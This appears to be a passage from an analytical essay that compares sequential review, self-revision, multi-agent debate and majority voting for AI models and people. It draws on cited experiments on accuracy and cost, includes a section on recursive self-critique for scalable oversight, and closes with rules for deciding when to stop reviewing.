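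This theory doesn't explain all the damage. On arithmetic, a single Qwen answer was right 81% of the time, but after five rounds the group was right only 67% of the time. A loss that large would be surprising if debate were neutral for each agent. The agents may have been abandoning right answers, as models did in many of the self-revision experiments.

Hu and colleagues proved that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions, according to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026). This is compatible with Choi and colleagues' neutral result because the two rest on different assumptions. Choi and colleagues assume that each agent's belief matches the average belief of those it listens to, and that right and wrong answers have equal influence.

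*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) identifies two ways to improve debate between agents. Starting with more varied answers raises the chance that at least one is right. Giving more weight to confident answers also helps, provided that they are more often right. For example, an agent might have 0.6 confidence in the right answer, weighted as heavily as five other agents' answers, and then see three right answers and two wrong ones. If those answers count equally, its confidence stays at 0.6. If the right answers are the confident ones and count double, it rises to 9/13, or about 0.69. If the wrong answers are the confident ones, it falls.

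### Revision against voting at equal cost

Debate often uses more computation than voting, so some researchers have fixed the amount of computation in advance. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) compared majority voting with a method that divides its computation between revising old answers and generating new ones. At the largest amount of computation tested, the two were level on three of five mathematics tests, and voting scored up to 7.3 percentage points higher on the other two. The mixed method collected about a sixth as many votes. It was faster, needing 41% to 61% as many sequential steps as a voting system that generated many of its answers one after another.

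Sharma and Chopra (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Sequential Edge*. They had models refine answers in sequence, then gave more weight in the vote to answers produced with less uncertainty. They report that this beats parallel voting with the same amount of computation. The weighting accounts for part of the result. With six steps on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.7% with weighted votes and 50.0% with equal ones, a difference of two problems out of 30. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) found that weighting by certainty also helps when the answers are independent, which suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on working in sequence.

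Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared teams with one model working alone. The questions required several linked facts, and every arrangement had the same total allowance of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, one worker after another handled them, and a final agent combined the results. In the parallel team, several workers answered independently and a judge chose one answer. These are averages over four models and two sets of questions:

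| Thinking tokens | One model alone | Sequential team | Debate | Parallel team with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |

At every budget above 100 tokens, the single model was the best or statistically tied with the best. The parallel team's poor results show a drawback of independence that the voting formula leaves out. If five workers share 500 tokens, each gets only 100, and five poor answers may be worth less than one good one. The teams' lead at 100 tokens is weaker evidence for teams than it appears, because much of it came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting does not precisely control how much thinking it does, and that a team making several calls can use more thinking tokens than a single model with the same nominal budget.

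Tran and Kiela also argue that messages between agents can lose information but cannot add any to what a single model already has. Like the similar argument about self-revision, this assumes that the model uses that information perfectly. Real models can lose track of a long or cluttered text, and Tran and Kiela expect well-organised teams to be competitive in those cases.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured the cost in dollars and included every call for judging or criticism. They gave each method up to four times the allowance of a single attempt. In parallel work, the model wrote three answers and then chose one. In revision, it criticised its answer and rewrote it if it found a problem. For tasks in phone-style apps, where actions can't be undone, the parallel method compared plans before carrying one out, while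 the revision method reviewed progress every two steps. These are the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with the average cost per task:

| | One attempt | Parallel | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60 tasks) | 76.7%, $0.051 | 86.7%, $0.176 | 80.0%, $0.096 |
| Programming (100 tasks) | 99.0%, $0.013 | 96.0%, $0.077 | 98.0%, $0.017 |
| App tasks (160 tasks) | 48.8%, $0.020 | 50.6%, $0.026 | 34.4%, $0.030 |

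Frequent self-review clearly hurt performance on the app tasks, reducing the number completed from 78 to 55. In mathematics, parallel work led to six more solved problems, but this gain could be due to chance after allowing for the number of comparisons.

The losses in programming came mostly from cases in which the model returned no usable choice. Across five models and 500 attempts, the models' own choices produced 376 correct programs. Keeping the first program whenever a model returned no usable choice raised the total to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples raised it to 453, out of 457 cases in which at least one program was correct, and cost 12% to 49% less. In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, judging produced 186 correct answers and voting produced 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Voting cost 12% to 21% less.

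Among people, sequential and independent review have performed about equally well. When each person in a chain could either revise the previous person's estimate or leave it alone, the chain did about as well as an average of independent estimates. At Lucent, repairing code between two inspections brought no clear benefit.

### Averaging independent forecasts

Averaging works well for forecasts because any disagreement between forecasters improves the average relative to its members. If $n$ forecasters give probabilities $p_i$ with an average of $\bar p$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 or 0, then

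$$(\bar p-y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the Brier score of the average forecast, where lower is better. It equals the forecasters' mean score minus a measure of how much they disagree, so the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. The best forecaster may still beat it.

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six frontier models read new papers on language processing and designed 415 small experiments. Each designer forecast whether its experiments would pass a threshold it had set. Fresh copies of all six models then made the same forecasts after seeing only the paper and short descriptions of the experiments. The average of these six forecasts scored 0.179, compared with 0.192 for the designers, who could also read the code and search the literature.

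The six judges' individual scores average about 0.192, so disagreement among them accounts for the whole improvement. One judge, GPT-6 Astra, matched the group's 0.179, but a user would have needed to know beforehand which judge to trust. Kanke reports no margin of error for the difference between the group and the designers. The comparison also sets six models' forecasts against one model's, and does not include a chain in which each judge revises the previous judge's forecast.

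### Reviewing the review

When work is too difficult for a reviewer to judge directly, the reviewer can instead judge someone else's criticism of it. A manager who can't check a proof might still be able to tell which of two experts has found a real gap in it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier at each level, from the work to a criticism of it to a criticism of that criticism.

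The participants were 32 graduates in China, most of them experienced data annotators. They worked on multiple-choice questions from school, university and civil service examinations, with 64 questions from each type. Some answered a question directly. Others saw two such answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and chose an answer. A third group saw the two answers and two critiques, and wrote a critique of the critiques.

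A critique of critiques first requires two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much work as five direct answers. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with a vote among answers or critiques that took the same total work. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | One answer | Vote among answers | One critique | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
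| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service test | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

The critique of critiques beat the vote among answers on all five tasks, by 1.6 to 8.8 points. This direct comparison of sequential and parallel work by people favours the sequential arrangement, but a single question is worth 1.6 points, so the smallest gains amount to only one or two questions. Compared with a vote among critiques, the critique of critiques gained 4.0 points in mathematics, 2.6 on the visual puzzles, and at most about one point on the others. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the first critique.

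The final step also took less time than answering directly in four of the five subjects. In Chinese reading, it took 10 minutes instead of 18. Mathematics was the exception, where it took about a minute longer. These times exclude the earlier participants' work, so they show that the last reviewer's job became easier, but not that the whole process took less time. Wen and colleagues added a third level of critique in two subjects, and accuracy rose again, from 60.9% to 67.2% in English and from 90.6% to 93.8% in mathematics.

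The third level was less successful when people reviewed AI output. Two Qwen2.5 models wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and a person made the final judgement. The questions were harder, and the models did better on them than the participants did.

| | Person alone | Model alone | Person's critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
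| Mathematics, 72B model | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B model | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

People who read the models' answers were more accurate than either the person or the model alone, which is encouraging for human oversight. But accuracy fell at the third level in all three rows, and in the English test it was slightly below the 64.8% that the 7B model reached with its own critique of critiques. Each drop was only one to three questions, so the drops may be chance, but these results don't support adding a third level.

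When one model reviewed another, a larger model's criticism of its own work generally gave a smaller critic useful material. A stronger critic did better by examining the answers directly, perhaps because the weaker model's critiques misled it. In a separate test of several models, critiques at any level rarely beat the models' first answers, although Qwen2.5-14B improved from level to level. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones find far more errors in code and papers.

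A more basic problem arises when the last reviewer relies on critiques alone, because they may omit something important. If neither of two reports on a contract mentions a harmful clause, a manager who reads only the reports cannot find it. Participants in this experiment could always go back to the question and the original answers, and an organisation copying the method should let its reviewers do the same.

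### What a layer costs

Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the software company Tailscale, argues in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026) that each layer of approval makes a job take ten times as long. In the essay's example, a bug fix takes 30 minutes to write and about five hours to get through a colleague's review. The job takes about a week if a team of architects has to approve a design, and 12 weeks if it has to get onto another team's schedule. Nearly all of the extra time is waiting. Pennarun offers the tenfold figure as a rule of thumb from experience, without theory or data to support it.

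In the Lucent experiment, it typically took about ten working days to get from requesting an inspection to finishing the meeting. At the median rate of effort, inspecting a 300-line unit took a total of about seven person-hours, so most of the delay came from waiting for people to be free.

The multiplier fits the results from Lucent much less well. Using four reviewers instead of one did not lengthen the wait there, and neither did holding two separate sessions, as long as they could run in parallel. The wait grew only when the author had to repair the code between sessions held by two-person teams. It then doubled from 10 days to 20, though that figure comes from just four inspections. In their follow-up analysis, Porter and colleagues also conclude that some combinations of changes greatly lengthened the wait.

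If similar layers add their waits together, we would expect two layers to take twice as long as one. For the total to grow tenfold at every step, each new layer must take far longer than all the previous layers combined. That happens in Pennarun's example because the approvals come from increasingly distant people, first a colleague at the next desk, then another department. The rule may describe large organisations reasonably well, but it combines the effects of the number of layers and the kind of layer.

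Faster drafting does little to shorten such a queue. If AI cuts the writing of the bug fix from 30 minutes to 3 and the review still takes five hours, the total falls by only 8%. AI reviewers can respond in minutes, so the main resources they require are money and people's time to deal with their comments.

Pennarun also describes steadily rising quality as the usual reason for adding checks, but argues that layers of inspection don't work and hide the causes of mistakes. Inspectors may relax because they rely on one another, and the people making the product may become careless too. The claim that review layers don't work is too sweeping, because reviewers in larger teams at Lucent showed no sign of slackening, and adding a statistician improved medical papers.

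The suggestion that reviewers should make their own comments unnecessary is easier to defend. If a reviewer keeps correcting the spacing in code, an automatic formatter can do it from then on. Most of the issues recorded in the Lucent meetings concerned style and readability, and tools could now handle many of those.

Using a better model to write the answer may also cost less than adding another layer of review. In the mathematics tests by Yang, Li and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 of 60 problems with three answers and a judging step, at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with a single answer, at $0.103. At off-peak prices, the DeepSeek process costs $0.088 per problem, which makes it a reasonable option for someone who can accept a few more errors.

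Kanke's experiment also compared single AI researchers with teams, in which two copies of a model proposed experiments, a third criticised them and a fourth made the final selection. Including the cost of running the experiments, a single researcher cost $15.31 on average and a team cost $23.93. Teams produced 0.71 more good experiments out of five, but the margin of error ran from 0.10 fewer to 1.52 more. The two smallest models gained most from working in teams, producing about one more good experiment out of five at about the same cost as working alone.

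### When to stop

In principle, a chain of reviews should stop once the work reaches the reviewer's ceiling, and Yang, Li and colleagues derive the same condition for self-revision. Applying this condition requires estimating the model's starting accuracy and both rates on a sample of work with known answers.

If reviews cost money, the chain should stop earlier. Let $N$ be the number of items, $v$ the value of one more right item and $c$ the cost of a review. Another pass is worth paying for only if

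$$N v\,\big[f(1-a)-e\,a\big] > c.$$

Suppose each additional correct statement in the manual is worth $15 and a review costs $500. For the weak draft, the first review is worth $825, the second about $536 and the third about $348. The company should stop after two reviews, at an accuracy of 0.791, although the ceiling is 0.857.

The number of changes left to make is a poor guide to when to stop editing, though many editors use it. The table tracks the weak draft through five reviews.

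| Review | Statements fixed | Statements spoiled | Total changes | Net gain | Share of changes that are fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 35 | 125 | 55 | 72% |
| 2 | 74 | 38 | 111 | 36 | 66% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 102 | 23 | 61% |
| 4 | 56 | 41 | 97 | 15 | 58% |
| 5 | 51 | 41 | 93 | 10 | 55% |

The net gain falls by more than 80%, while the number of changes falls by only a quarter. Even a small number of changes can be mostly harmful. On the strong draft, the same reviewer would make only about 63 changes at the first review, and three-quarters of them would be harmful.

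The share of changes that are improvements is more informative, and a company can estimate it without checking the whole document. Someone who knows the subject can compare a random sample of changed passages with the earlier versions, without knowing which version is which. If about half or fewer of the changes are improvements, further review by the same reviewer is pointless. A sample of 50 has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is small enough to easily distinguish the first review in the table from one at the ceiling, but too large to do the same for the fifth.

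Letting the model decide when its answer is good enough is cheaper but may achieve very little. In the revision method that Yang, Li and colleagues tested, the model kept its first answer whenever its own criticism found no problem. Two models each used the method on 160 mathematics and programming tasks. Compared with single attempts, it changed the result on only four of the 320, two for the better and two for the worse, and raised average costs by 23% to 88%. Models approve too many of their own mistakes for their approval to be a reliable sign that the work is finished.

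Stopping when a text no longer changes has a similar weakness, since GPT-5.5 could return an abstract unchanged with a false claim still in it. The rule does at least prevent spending on more rounds after the edits have stopped.

A fixed limit of one or two passes is a sensible default when the reviewer has no new evidence, because most of the self-revision and translation loops had made most of their progress by then. More passes can be worthwhile if the loop keeps bringing in new information. In the table-search experiment, Qwen3-30B was still finding more correct tables in the seventh round. Where reliable tests exist, the loop can stop as soon as the work passes them, but if the tests are imperfect, it also needs a limit on retries.
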